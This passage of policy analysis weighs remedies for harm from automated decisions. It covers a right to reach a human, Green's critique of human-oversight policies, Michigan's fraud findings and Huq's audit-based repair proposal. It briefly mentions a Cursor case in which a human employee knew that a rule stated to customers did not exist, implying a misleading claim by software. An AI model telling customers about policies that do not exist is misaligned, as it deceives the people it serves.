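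Customers most often ask for a route to a human, and it is easy to overrate. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people often can't provide the oversight such policies expect of them. Michigan's investigators, for example, often made wrong fraud findings too. The route works when the person has information the software lacks and is allowed to act on it, as an employee at Cursor did, knowing that no such rule existed. It also helps only those who use it, and Huq expects wealthier and better-informed people to use it most.

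Huq's own proposal would help people who never complain, because it makes the operator repair the system for everybody. It fits the equal-outcomes claim better than the other remedies because it requires proof of the results. It doesn't address deception or a customer's wish to deal with a person. Huq offers it tentatively and leaves most of the standard undefined, beyond requiring sound data and performance that is normal for the industry. A claimant can't tell from a single letter whether the software is well calibrated, so the right would need an outside auditor who can order the operator to switch the software off until it passes.
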